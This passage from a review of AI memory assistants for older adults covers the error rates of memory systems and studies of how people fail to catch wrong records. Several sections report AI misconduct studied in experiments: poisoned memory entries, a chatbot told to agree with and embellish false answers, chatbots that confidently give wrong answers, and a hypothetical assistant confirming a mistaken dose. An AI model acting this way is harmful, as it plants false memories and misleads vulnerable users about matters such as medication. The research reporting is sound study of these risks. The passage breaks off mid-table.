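- Hallucination adds something that neither the conversation nor the earlier records support. The record might say that the tablets are for her heart when nobody mentioned it.

Their examples from existing systems include some strange mistakes. One text said that nothing survived of the mosaics in a church, but a system stored a description of the mosaics as lively. Another text listed sample commands for a voice assistant, such as "add new email to contacts", and a system recorded that the user had added an email on a particular date. If a nurse said "some people take two", an assistant that made the second kind of mistake could record that this patient takes two.

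Yang and colleagues trained a language model to make fewer such mistakes by rewarding it for updates that a second model judged complete and accurate. On their own test data, 8.08% of its updates contained an omission, 0.14% a corruption and 0.01% a hallucination. The improvements they report imply that the best earlier systems had rates of about 13.5%, 0.7% and 0.02%. Omissions are by far the most common because a summary has to leave things out. Another language model judged the updates, so these rates also depend on its accuracy.

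The conditions attached to an instruction, such as the day a dose goes up, are especially easy to lose. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four memory systems on invented rules. One rule was that a character called Thorne starts making clockwork automatons only if he rates his motivation at 8 out of 10 or more. One system stored that Thorne builds automatons and keeps a chart of his motivation, but lost the threshold. When asked whether he would start one on a day when his motivation was 5 out of 10, the assistant answered "Probably not a full new build right now", although the right answer was no.

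In a harder version, Garg and colleagues spread each rule over three sentences, which is closer to how people talk. All four systems compressed the text too much, changing the rule or dropping important details. Stronger language models inside the systems helped little and sometimes made results worse, partly because they could write wordier records. The researchers wrote their tests to provoke failures, so the results show where the systems fail, but not how often they would fail in daily use.

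Keeping the whole conversation word for word avoids these mistakes. Garg and colleagues tried this too, and found that it worked best on rules with conditions. It worked worst when the answer depended on several facts from different conversations, because the search often missed some of them. A system could keep both, as REMORA does, and use the summary for searching and the full text for checking.

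### Keeping records up to date

A memory aid also has to replace old records, for example when a dose changes. Yang and colleagues compared several systems on HaluMem, a test built from about 30,000 turns of conversation with 20 users. Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to their own products, missed 74% of the updates it should have made. Zep, a similar product, missed 52%, and the researchers' own system missed 49%.

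Very few of the updates contained anything invented (0.45% for Mem0), but 19% of Mem0's answers did. Missing records may explain part of the difference, since a language model that finds nothing useful can still produce an answer. The researchers' own system gave invented answers to only 6% of questions. That figure is hard to interpret, however, because the system's published rates for correct, invented and missing answers add up to 74%, while the other systems' rates add up to about 100%.

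*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for five ways of giving an assistant a memory. On LongMemEval, which asks about facts from many past conversations, the best system answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 7% for an assistant with no memory. On the longest conversations in another test, BEAM, the best score was 60%.

STALE tests whether an assistant detects that something it has stored is out of date. The simplest method, which puts the recent history into the language model's input without searching or summarising, scored highest at 70%. The other four systems scored between 36% and 57%. The researchers ran each system once, with the language model's extended reasoning switched off, so other settings might give better scores.

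Correcting a record was much harder. A simulated user asked the assistant to change a fact. This counted as a success only if the assistant then gave the updated answer to questions that depended on that fact, without repeating the old one. No system succeeded in more than 6 of 164 requests (3.66%). Requests to delete a fact succeeded at most 47% of the time. If the woman's daughter tells an assistant like these that the dose is one tablet, it may still answer "two".

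People can also create wrong records on purpose. Goel and colleagues planted 360 misleading entries in one system, and its answers were unaffected only 40% of the time. When a language model screened new entries before storing them, that share rose to 85%. The researchers wrote the entries directly into the store, so they did not test whether a dishonest caller could plant one just by talking.

Privacy settings can also create gaps. Goel and colleagues tested instructions such as "Do not retain the user's health information", which would make a system discard a medication schedule. The filter that enforced these instructions also lost about 16% of the facts it was allowed to keep. Someone who forgets turning on such a setting may expect the assistant to know her dose.

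### From the record to an answer

Finding the right record is difficult because people's questions often use different words from the stored record. The woman may ask about her "tablets" when the record says "medicine", so REMORA searches by meaning as well as by exact words. It also searches by the people and places named in the question, and by date, since a question such as "What did she say yesterday?" contains almost nothing else to search for.

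Each search produces a ranked list. REMORA combines the lists by giving each record a score of 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) for every list in which it appears, then adding the scores. If the nurse's instruction comes first in one list and third in another, its total is 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032.

This score depends only on the order of the records, not on how well they match the question. If nobody recorded a conversation about the lease on her flat, some record will still come first when she asks about it. The paper's outline of the method includes a minimum score below which REMORA would refuse to answer, but the system the researchers built does not have one. It relies on the language model to detect that the records do not contain the answer. Jawaid and colleagues say this is the first thing they would change.

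REMORA then instructs the language model to answer only from the records it has found, to name the conversation they came from, and otherwise to reply that the memory is not available. It also shortens the answer so that the user can take it in quickly. The researchers argue that shortening cannot add anything the records do not support. It can still remove something the user needs, for example by reducing "one until Thursday, then two" to "two".

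Language models also make mistakes when the search finds the right record. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, the system found a record that a man gives a carved coin to friends of at least seven years. Asked about a friend of eight years, the model answered "Probably — but not guaranteed." Such errors were rare, except when the researchers asked about one person and the search returned records about others. The model sometimes replied that it had no memory of the person and then answered from somebody else's habits. An assistant that keeps notes for a married couple might tell the wife her husband's medication dose as if it were her own.

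### Why a source is not enough

Tying each answer to a stored record protects against answers that the language model makes up, but not against errors in the record. If the transcript wrongly reads "One tablet a day until Tuesday, then two", an assistant that answers "two" on Wednesday is following the record correctly, and it can cite the conversation and its time. The citation may even make the wrong dose more convincing.

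Showing the user the original words helps most when the mistake is in the summary. A woman who reads "One tablet a day until Thursday, then two" under an answer of "two" can see at once that something is wrong. Jawaid and colleagues describe showing the original words as the only available defence against transcription errors, but it is weaker there because the transcript contains the same wrong word as the summary. A reader might still notice that the word does not fit the sentences around it, for example if the nurse went on to say "so that's three days on one". Playing back the recording would be a better check, if the system has kept it and she can hear it clearly.

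REMORA can also make the original words slow to find. Jawaid and colleagues' design links each record to the exact passage it came from, but the system they built can trace an answer only to the whole conversation. The conversations they wrote for testing are 503 to 642 words long, which is a lot for someone to search while keeping her question in mind.

Little is known about how well REMORA works. The researchers prepared 250 test questions, 70 of them about things that never came up in the conversations, but they report no measurements of whether the system finds the right records, stays faithful to them or declines to answer when it should. They also tried it with ten people who said they had memory difficulties, but did not check for diagnoses. The participants recorded short scripted conversations and then asked the system about them, with the researchers in the room.

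Direct questions usually worked, while background noise and overlapping speech caused trouble. Every session included a question about something nobody had recorded, but the paper does not report how often the system declined to answer it. Jawaid and colleagues describe what happened in the pilot and draw no statistical conclusions.

### What tests of Memoro and MemPal measured

Two earlier assistants from the MIT Media Lab, a US research laboratory, have better evidence that they help people, though on narrower tasks. In *Memoro*, Zulfikar, Chan and Maes (2024) tested a wearable audio assistant with 20 people during a live conversation. Participants could ask it a question aloud or request a suggestion without saying what they needed. They spent less time handling the device, felt more confident about what they recalled, and conversed as well as before. Greater confidence is an improvement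 only when the assistant is right, because a confident user is less likely to check a wrong answer.

In *MemPal*, Maniar, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested their assistant with 15 MIT Media Lab volunteers aged 65 or over, in the volunteers' own homes. The user wears a camera round the neck, and a language model that can process images writes a diary of what she does with her hands (MIT Media Lab, *AI assistive technology offers potential to support older adults with independent living*). She can then ask where she left something. The volunteers were better at finding objects with spoken help than with no aid.

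This is the more relevant of the two studies for an older person living at home, but finding objects is an unusually safe test. If MemPal sends her to the kitchen shelf and her glasses are not there, she discovers the mistake immediately, whereas she may never discover that she took the wrong dose. The system can also answer questions about past actions, such as whether she has taken her tablets, and the object-finding result does not show how reliable those answers are.

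### Memory in products people already use

Goel and colleagues list ChatGPT and Claude among the chat assistants that now remember users' preferences and earlier conversations. They also name Grok Bot and Meta's Muse, which are agents, or assistants that carry out tasks over time and keep information from one task to the next. The scores they report do not apply directly to any of these products, because they tested systems that developers and researchers can plug into their own assistants.

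Makers of those plug-in systems usually publish figures for accuracy, speed and cost. Goel and colleagues found that Mem0 and a competitor, Hindsight, did not report how well they protect private information or whether users can correct what they store. The second omission is serious for someone with a failing memory, because her relatives need to be able to fix a wrong record.

Asking an assistant what it remembers is not a reliable way to find such errors. When Goel and colleagues tried this, the most accurate system scored 84% for giving a complete and truthful account. They recommend screens on which people can see and change the stored records. A daughter choosing an assistant or a wearable recorder for her mother could look for such a screen, and find out whether the device keeps the audio or only a transcript, how it labels speakers, and whether it shows the recorded words an answer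 is based on.

### Errors a system could flag

A system could detect some mistakes and warn its user. REMORA tracks every recording's progress and alerts the user if processing fails. Jawaid and colleagues think a memory aid's worst failure is to leave someone believing that it saved a conversation when it did not.

Speech software can often estimate how likely each word is to be right, so an assistant could mark a doubtful day or number. It could also compare each summary with the transcript, as the second model in Yang and colleagues' training does, and flag a missing condition. If one record gives the dose as one tablet and another as two, the assistant could point out the conflict. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) introduces a test that separates information a system should accept from information it should reject or leave pending. A new dose could stay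 pending until a relative or the clinic confirmed it.

Other mistakes leave no trace inside the system. The software may give a high score to a wrong word. If the system has deleted the transcript, it can no longer detect omissions from the summary. It also has no record of what the nurse pointed to on the packet, of a slip she made, or of a letter that arrived on Tuesday and changed the dose. An assistant can detect these errors only by comparing its record with a separate source, such as a photograph of the pharmacist's label taken when the woman first opened the box.

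## Do people notice when their memory aid is wrong?

Software can flag some errors in a record, but the person using it has to catch the rest. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by secretly changing lists that volunteers had typed for their own use less than a minute earlier. A typed list is a much simpler aid than an AI assistant, and it can't argue for a mistake as a chatbot can. But the volunteers should be unusually well placed to notice a change, because they have just typed every word themselves.

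### Adding a word to someone's list

*Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In the first, 72 students each heard four lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed every word into a computer file. After each list, the researcher switched off the screen while the student counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. With the file back on screen, the student then wrote the words on paper and noted beside each one, from 0% to 100%, how sure they were that they had heard it. While the student counted after the fourth list, the researcher added a word to the top or middle of the file.

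All 72 students wrote down the extra word. When it was in the middle of the list, they were on average 79% sure they had heard it, compared with 89% for the real words. When it came first, the average was 46%, because about equal numbers of students were nearly certain they had heard it and nearly certain they had not. Part of this difference arose because students were less sure of opening words in general. They were only 70% sure of a real word at the top of the list.

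The researchers then asked whether anything had stood out, and most students mentioned nothing relevant. Finally, the researchers said they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out. Only 28% identified it when it was in the middle and 53% when it came first, compared with about 5% expected from guessing.

Copying the word does not prove that a student trusted it. Nineteen students, 17 of whom had the word at the top of the list, wrote it down and then rated it 0% likely. They may have used the file to decide what to write and their own memory to decide how sure they were, or they may have thought they were supposed to copy the file. There was also no penalty for copying. A stricter count includes only students who wrote the word down, were 100% sure of it, reported nothing odd and then failed to pick it out. By that count, the change completely fooled 33% of those with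 the word in the middle and 19% of those with it at the top.

The second experiment tested whether the added word got into people's own memories. After 40 students used the altered file, they took a surprise recognition test without it. They said the added word was on the last list 60% of the time, compared with 66% for the list's real words and 2.5% for new words. In the third experiment, 120 students judged each word on a screen with the file open, instead of copying the list, and later took the same surprise test.

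| Experiment and place of the added word | Copied or accepted it with the file open | Picked it out when told that one might have been added | Said it was on the list, without the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, top of list | 100% | 53% | not tested |
| First, middle | 100% | 28% | not tested |
| Second, middle | 100% | 28% | 60% |
| Third, top of list | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Third, middle | 78% | 18% | 45% |

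The percentages are rough because each student was given only one added word. Average confidence in a word in the middle, for example, was 79% in the first experiment and 50% in the second, although the procedure up to that point was the same. The advantage of the top position had also largely disappeared by the third experiment. But in all three experiments most people accepted the added word, and few could find it afterwards.

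Students showed some signs of noticing the change. They were less sure of the added word than of real ones, and in the third experiment those who accepted an added word in the middle of the list took about 1.6 seconds to do so, compared with 1.1 seconds for a real word. The added word seems to have made them hesitate, but most still accepted it.

### Explaining the mismatch away

In research on misleading information, discrepancy detection means noticing that a new detail conflicts with what one remembers. People who notice the conflict are less likely to absorb the false detail. Risko and colleagues give two reasons why people who store information outside their heads may miss such conflicts.

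Relying on a memory aid encourages weak learning, or encoding, which leaves people without a clear memory to check a wrong entry against. Weak encoding can produce false memories as well as gaps. When Magen and Tomer-Offen unexpectedly took away students' lists, those who had counted on having them wrote down an average of 2.60 words that were not on the list, compared with 1.15 among students who had not counted on them. The researchers did not test this difference because there were so few errors.

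The other reason is that people know that they forget what they store. An entry that the woman with the tablets does not remember need not look wrong to her, because she can tell herself that she must have forgotten it. Risko and colleagues call this a forgetting rationale, and it is often sound reasoning. Suppose that one entry in 100 is wrong, and that she recognises 70% of the true entries and wrongly feels that she recognises 4% of the false ones. These were the students' rates for real and new words in the third experiment when they had no file. If an entry seems unfamiliar, the chance that it is wrong is

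(0.01 × 0.96) / (0.01 × 0.96 + 0.99 × 0.30), or about 3%.

When an entry seems unfamiliar, she is right to blame her memory 97 times in 100. If her memory gets worse and she recognises only 20% of true entries, the chance that an unfamiliar one is wrong is about 1%, roughly the same as for any other entry. But if the aid is wrong one time in ten, as an AI assistant might be, the chance is 26% with the better memory and 12% with the worse one. Someone who learned to blame her own memory over years of using a reliable diary may therefore keep doing so with a less reliable aid, when it is no longer safe.

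### What happens after a warning

Risko's laboratory then tested whether people are better at spotting errors in their file once they know it can be wrong. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Memory Store Reduces Susceptibility*, gave 32 students five lists and added a word to the middle of the fourth and fifth. After the fourth list, the researchers told the students which word had been added and asked whether they had noticed. The share who accepted the added word fell from 94% on the fourth list to 72% on the fifth, and the drop was only just statistically significant. Every student accepted the real word used for comparison on both lists.

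Since nearly every word in that test was genuine, students may have got into the habit of saying yes. Pereira and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 160 people online, who had to type only the words they believed were on the original list. Only half of them learned about the first added word.

| Group | Typed the added word, fourth list | Typed the added word, fifth list | Typed the real comparison word, fourth list | Typed the real comparison word, fifth list |
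|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told after the fourth list | 78% | 41% | 93% | 90% |
| Not told | 65% | 58% | 94% | 88% |

The groups already differed on the fourth list, before anyone had been warned, so the drop within each group is a better measure of the warning's effect than the final figures. Acceptance of wrong entries fell by 37 percentage points among people who were warned and by 7 among those who were not. The warning barely changed how often people accepted the real word, so the warned group became better at telling right entries from wrong ones, which calibrated reliance requires.

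Despite the warning, two people in five still accepted a false word a few minutes after learning of another one. The warning was also more informative than most, because it named the error, came straight after it and told people what kind of change to look for. The result therefore offers limited guidance on how an assistant should word its own warnings.

Pereira and colleagues suggest that people may have improved because they studied the fifth list harder, or because they consulted their own memories more when deciding what to accept. The two groups reported relying on the file to a similar degree, which is weak evidence against the second explanation, though people may not judge this well. Across both groups, those who said they had relied more on memory were less likely to accept the added word. Expecting to lose the file should also help, since Kelly and Risko found that people learn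 a list better when they know they will not have the file.

Someone who cannot learn the list even when she tries has less to gain from such a warning. She may also forget the warning.

Asking people whether they notice errors may make them seem better at catching errors than they are. In the first of these two experiments, 19% of students said they had noticed the added word on the fourth list, but only 6% had rejected it. In the second, 40% of those asked said they had noticed, but only 22% had left it out. Some people may have claimed in hindsight to have noticed, while others may have seen something odd and trusted the file anyway.

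### Older people and the source of a memory

All of these volunteers were students or people recruited online. Older people may find the task harder because ageing tends to weaken source memory, the memory for where information came from. The woman with the tablets may clearly remember the words "two tablets" but not whether she heard them from the nurse, read them on her phone or followed that instruction for an earlier medicine.

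Jacoby and Rhodes, in *False Remembering in the Aged* (2006), explain this by distinguishing recollection, which is deliberately remembering a particular event, from familiarity and habit, which work automatically. In one of Jacoby's experiments, people read some words one, two or three times, heard a different list, and then took a test in which they had to accept only the words they had heard. Younger adults made fewer mistakes about the words they had read three times than about those they had read once, because they could remember reading them. Adults aged 65 and over made more mistakes about the words they had read three times, because repetition had made the words familiar and older adults were less able to remember why. Younger adults who had to answer quickly made the same kind of mistake, so age is not the only cause.

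Anyone who consults the same record every day could mistake its errors for their own memories. An older user who reads a wrong dose on her phone each morning will find it more familiar each time, and may come to think she remembers it from the clinic.

Jacoby and Rhodes also describe an elderly mathematics professor who could not find his return ticket after a conference. He bought another, flew home and rang his wife to ask her to collect him from the airport. She could not, because he had driven their only car to the conference. He had forgotten driving there and followed his usual habits.

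Hay and Jacoby measured the two kinds of memory separately. They first showed people some word pairs often, such as "organ" with "music" on 75% of occasions, and others less often, such as "organ" with "piano" on 25%. People then studied a short list containing one pair or the other and had to complete it from memory. When the list contained the usual pair, they could get it right by recollection (*R*) or, if that failed, by habit (*H*). When it contained the unusual pair, habit gave the wrong answer:

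correct on usual pairs = *R* + *H*(1 − *R*)

habitual mistakes on unusual pairs = *H*(1 − *R*)

Subtracting the second from the first gives *R*. For example, someone who is correct on 80% of usual pairs and makes the habitual mistake on 30% of unusual ones has a recollection score of 50% and a habit score of 30 ÷ (100 − 50), or 60%. If their recollection falls to 30% while habit stays the same, they are still correct on 72% of usual pairs, but they make the habitual mistake on 42% of unusual ones. Hay and Jacoby found this pattern with age. Habit was about equally strong in younger and older adults, but older adults recollected less, so habit decided more of their answers.

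Memory software also makes this kind of error when it misses an update and keeps an old dose. If the woman took two tablets a day of her previous medicine, she and the assistant may both answer "two" for the same reason. The earlier calculation, in which their agreement raised the chance of a correct dose from 90% to 97%, assumed that their mistakes were independent.

Suppose instead that the assistant makes ten mistakes in every 100 answers and she makes the same mistake in eight of those cases. She is still right 80 times, including two when the assistant is wrong, so they are both right 78 times. They agree 86 times, and the dose is right in 78 of those cases, or about 91%. The assistant alone is right 90% of the time, so she learns almost nothing from agreeing with it, although her memory is as accurate as before.

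### Misleading cues and confident mistakes

A wrong answer can also stop an older person from searching her memory. Jacoby, Bishara and colleagues (2005) ran four experiments in which a word, sometimes correct and sometimes misleading, flashed up just before people had to recall what they had studied. Older adults were ten times as likely as younger adults to falsely remember misleading information, even when both groups had learned the material equally well.

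Jacoby and colleagues found that recollection and habit alone could not explain the older adults' answers. They had to add "capture", the chance that a person accepts the misleading word without trying to recollect. Jacoby and Rhodes compare this to a fraudster who tells an older customer, "I told you that the repair cost X, and you agreed to pay." An assistant that announces "the nurse said two" presents its answer in much the same way, though without intent to deceive. The user may do better to try to recall the dose before asking.

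The experiments also let people skip questions. Younger adults improved their accuracy by skipping questions they were unsure about, but older adults gained much less from this option. Checking an assistant requires a similar skill, because users have to recognise when they do not know the answer.

Warnings may also work less well in later life. Jacoby and Rhodes describe a study by McCabe and Smith that used themed word lists like those of Lu and colleagues. Warning people about the missing theme word before they studied the list made them less likely to accept it, but older adults improved only about half as much as younger ones. When the warning came between study and test, only younger adults improved substantially. If this carries over to memory aids, waiting until an older person asks her question to tell her that her assistant is unreliable may be too late.

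Older people can also be very sure of their mistakes. In another study that Jacoby and Rhodes describe, people watched slides of a theft and then answered questions that mentioned objects that were not in the slides, such as a can of Coke. Older adults were more likely than younger ones to say later that they had seen the objects. They were also more confident in these false memories and described them more vividly. Chad Dodson and Lacy Krueger, who studied the same problem in eyewitnesses, argued that older witnesses who are highly confident but mistaken could lead to more wrongful convictions as populations age, according to the University of Virginia.

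*False Recognition in Short-Term Memory* describes one explanation for such confidence, called misrecollection. An older person may combine real details from different events into a single false memory, which feels convincing because each part of it happened. The woman may correctly remember the nurse's face and the words "two a day", but it was her husband who said them.

The evidence is mixed. *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks* lists three common kinds of experiment in which older adults form more false memories, but also cites studies that found no difference. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review, also reports conflicting results on whether older people's confidence is a poorer guide to their accuracy. In one study by Dodson, older adults' confidence was less informative when they judged where information came from, but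 not when they judged whether they had encountered it before. In a more recent study of paired faces and professions, older adults' confidence was an especially poor guide when each face and profession was familiar but the researchers had swapped the pairings. An assistant makes the same kind of error when it attaches the right dose to the wrong medicine.

Older people's unprompted recall is much more dependable. In *The Truth Is Out There*, younger and older adults took part in real events that the researchers could check, then described them days to years later. Older people recalled fewer details, but 93% to 95% of the details recalled were accurate at every age. So if, before hearing the assistant's answer, an older user says that the nurse mentioned Thursday, she is probably right. Her agreement with an answer she has just heard deserves less weight.

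### Altered records of people's own lives

One study comes closer to the use of a memory aid because it tested older people on accounts of events from their own lives. In *Recognition accuracy for original and altered verbal memory reports in older adults* (2009), 33 people judged which reports of their memories were authentic and which the researchers had altered. They had described these memories to the researchers a year earlier.

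Participants were good at noticing changes when the event was recent, when it was strongly emotional and when the change affected something central to the story. They made more mistakes when the event was long past and the change was to a minor detail and plausible. The owner of a recording app would probably notice if it described a daughter's wedding as a funeral, but might not notice if it moved a hospital appointment from Tuesday to Thursday. The dose of a tablet is medically important, but it may be a minor detail in someone's memory of a clinic visit. All the participants were older adults, so the study does not show whether younger people would have done better.

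Older adults may sometimes be misled less by an inaccurate record, but only because they absorb less from any record, including accurate ones. *Modifying memory for a museum tour in older adults* tested this with photographs. Reviewing photos of a tour made people better at recognising what they had seen, but also more likely to mistake new photos that the researchers had paired with the real ones for part of their tour. Both effects were stronger when the review brought the tour back more fully, and both were smaller in older adults.

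### Older people with a faulty medication aid

A medicine aid tests this more directly than a list of words. In *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*, Ho, Kiff and colleagues describe a simulation in which Geoffrey Ho had younger and older adults follow a medicine schedule with a computer's help. The computer told them which medicines to take, when and how much, but it sometimes missed a dose or stated the wrong amount.

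Older adults trusted the computer more and made more mistakes as a result. They were more likely to miss the medicine when it gave no reminder, and to take the wrong dose when it gave one. These mistakes were more common when the computer was usually right, but they were still frequent when it was right only 67.5% of the time.

The older adults tended to check the computer more than the younger ones did, so inattention does not fit as an explanation. Ho and colleagues think the cause is partly working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. A person who cannot keep an accurate picture of her medicines in mind has nothing to compare the instruction with, however often she looks at it. Checking also adds to the tasks she already has, which may explain why age differences appeared in a flight simulation with three tasks but not in similar studies with one or two. Home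 life may be closer to the three-task simulation when a visitor arrives or the telephone rings just as a tablet is due.

Older adults may also learn less from an aid's mistakes. In an experiment by Sanford and Maule, people looked for faults in three machines, which produced 60%, 30% and 10% of the faults. With practice, younger adults learned to check the worst machine first, but older adults did not. An older user might similarly see her assistant make several mistakes without learning that it is reliable about appointments but unreliable about doses.

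Older people may rely on automation without liking it. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes experiments in which older adults depend too much on imperfect automation, and opinion surveys in which they are more negative than younger adults about self-driving cars. These findings are compatible because, as Lee and See point out, trust and reliance are different, and someone who distrusts a technology may still follow it when she has no better answer.

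People do notice some errors. Honeywell, where Ho and colleagues worked, put a home monitoring system into eleven older people's homes in 2003. One user complained that it had reminded her to take a medicine she had taken half an hour earlier. The system was working as designed, because she had taken the medicine one minute outside the allowed period, but at least one user stopped trusting it after such incidents. The woman who complained could tell the reminder was wrong because she remembered taking the medicine, but someone who had forgotten might have taken a second dose.

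Ho and colleagues suggest that older people may be better off with a very reliable aid even if it makes them careless, as designers sometimes worry it will. An example with invented figures supports this. If an aid is right 67.5% of the time and its user catches one error in five, she will follow 26 wrong instructions in every 100. If another aid is right 95% of the time and its user catches no errors, she will follow five. To make up for the difference, the first user would have to catch a far larger share of errors than people did in any of these studies. The comparison would change if the more reliable aid's rare errors were also the most dangerous ones.

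### Altered aids and impaired memory

No experiment seems to have secretly altered the memory aids of people with MCI or dementia, so predictions about them rest on studies of healthy people. People with either condition would probably catch fewer errors than healthy older adults, because they remember less to check an entry against and have more reason to blame their own memory for a mismatch. Those who are unaware of their memory loss might instead reject correct entries they do not remember, and might appear vigilant if researchers tested them only with false ones. An experiment would therefore need to include both false entries and true ones that people had forgotten, and could use something harmless, such as a shopping list.

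Such people might also catch different errors. The healthy volunteers in the 2009 study were best at judging altered reports of recent events, but Alzheimer's disease usually damages recent memories before old ones. A woman in its early stages might spot a mistake about the street where she grew up and miss one about yesterday's visit to the clinic. If so, her relatives could easily overestimate how well she checks her assistant, because the errors they see her correct would mostly be about the distant past.

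## What do chatbots do to recall, false memories and error detection?

A chatbot can defend a wrong answer, unlike the typed lists in the altered-list experiments. Researchers have tested what people remember after learning from a chatbot, whether talking to one can give them false memories, and how often they catch its mistakes. Most participants were students or online volunteers with healthy memories.

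### What people remember after studying with a chatbot

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, asked 120 business students at a Brazilian university to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, while the others had to use textbooks, course notes and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later, 85 of the students took a surprise multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT users got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

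The ChatGPT users had studied for 3.2 hours on average and the others for 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65, so shorter study accounts for roughly two fifths of the gap. In Kelly and Risko's list experiments, study time also explained only part of the loss.

Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, but they may instead have learned less. Barcaui did not test anyone straight after the talks, and the paper's forgetting curves are based on the assumption that everyone started at 100%. The test also covered all the topics, although each student presented only one. Nobody checked whether the comparison group avoided chatbots, and if some students used them, the true gap may be larger.

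Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, tested 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 in English schools. The pupils studied two passages and took tests on them three days later. They understood and remembered more when they had taken notes, with or without a chatbot's help, than when they had only used the chatbot. Most still preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. The study had no group that only read the passages, so using the chatbot may still have been better than reading alone.

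Chatbots also seem to do slightly worse than search engines, though the evidence is thinner:

- *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. They developed shallower knowledge from a language model's summaries than from web searches, even when the core facts were the same. The proposed reason is that a summary does the finding and combining that searchers otherwise do for themselves. Some of this evidence is people's own reports of how much they knew.
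- *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) found lower scores after learning with ChatGPT than with Google, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published p-value of 0.069 fits a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would roughly double it.
- *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Google both helped people with the task in front of them, but neither gave a lasting advantage in what they retained.

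Other studies found no harm, or a benefit. In a randomised trial reported in *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, 50 undergraduates wrote an essay without help 14 days after a first session. Those who had used a language model in the first session scored 6.50 on average, and the others 6.23. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 points better with the model to 1.1 points worse, so the trial was too small to rule out either a benefit or a harm. It also measured essay writing, which depends less on remembering particular facts.

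Reviews of education research are more favourable. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025 that linked language models to moderate or large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials with 955 students and found that personalised learning aids built on language models raised knowledge scores by 0.53 standard deviations. The reviewers rated the certainty of this result as very low and estimated that the effect in a new trial could range from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88 standard deviations.

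Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers test people. Kreijkes and colleagues point out that several earlier studies let students use the chatbot during the assessment, so the scores partly measured the chatbot. The kind of use also matters. The health students had aids intended for learning, whereas Barcaui's students used ChatGPT however they liked. Someone who asks an assistant for her dose isn't trying to learn anything, so she is closer to Barcaui's students. If she can still form new memories, the English pupils' results suggest that writing the answer down herself would help her remember it.

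### False memories from a conversation

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a misleading question can change what a witness remembers. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot strengthens this effect. Elizabeth Loftus, a co-author, did much of the original research on witnesses.

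The researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute film of a shop robbery. One group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the five mentioned a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Some people answered on an online form and some to a chatbot that followed a script. The rest talked to a chatbot based on a language model, which the researchers had told to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If someone said yes to the camera question, this chatbot called the answer correct, added details about the car and praised the person's attention.

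| What people did before the memory test | False details remembered straight away | False details remembered a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Answered no questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Answered on a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Talked to a scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Talked to a chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is the average share of the five false details that each person accepted (1.82 out of five), although the paper sometimes describes it as the share of people misled. The difference in harm between the scripted chatbot and the form was within the margin of chance, so the agreement and added detail seem to have mattered more than the chat format.

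A week later, the gap in false memories between people who had used the agreeing chatbot and those who had used the form had shrunk from about 15 percentage points to under 8. It shrank because the form's users had come to accept more false details, not because the chatbot's users had corrected their memories. The agreeing chatbot's users were still more confident in their false memories than people who had answered no questions.

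Chan and colleagues built their chatbot to mislead. The following year, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested a subtler method in *Slip Through the Chat*. They had 180 people read an article and then talk with a chatbot that slipped false details into the conversation. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, this produced false memories and made people less confident about what they remembered correctly. PsyPost adds that the researchers tested people immediately, on material that had no personal importance to them.

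Pictures can have a similar effect. In another experiment described by the MIT Media Lab, people looked at photographs and later saw them unchanged, edited by AI or turned into AI-generated videos. Videos made from edited photographs led to 2.05 times as many false recollections as unchanged photographs, and people were 1.19 times as confident in those false recollections. An app that tidies up or animates family photographs could alter people's memories without anyone intending it.

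A memory assistant could also create false memories by accident. The woman with the tablets might misremember and ask, "The nurse said two, didn't she?" If the assistant agrees and adds that she should take them with food, it has confirmed and embellished a mistake as Chan and colleagues' chatbot did, except that she supplied the false detail herself. How often this happens depends on how readily an assistant agrees with its user, and none of these experiments measured that in ordinary products.

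### How often people accept a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 238 people could consult a chatbot and 121 had no chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, to others.

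People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They used it on just over half the puzzles, and usually accepted its answer when they did. In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

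| Conditions | Followed the chatbot when it was right | Followed the chatbot when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
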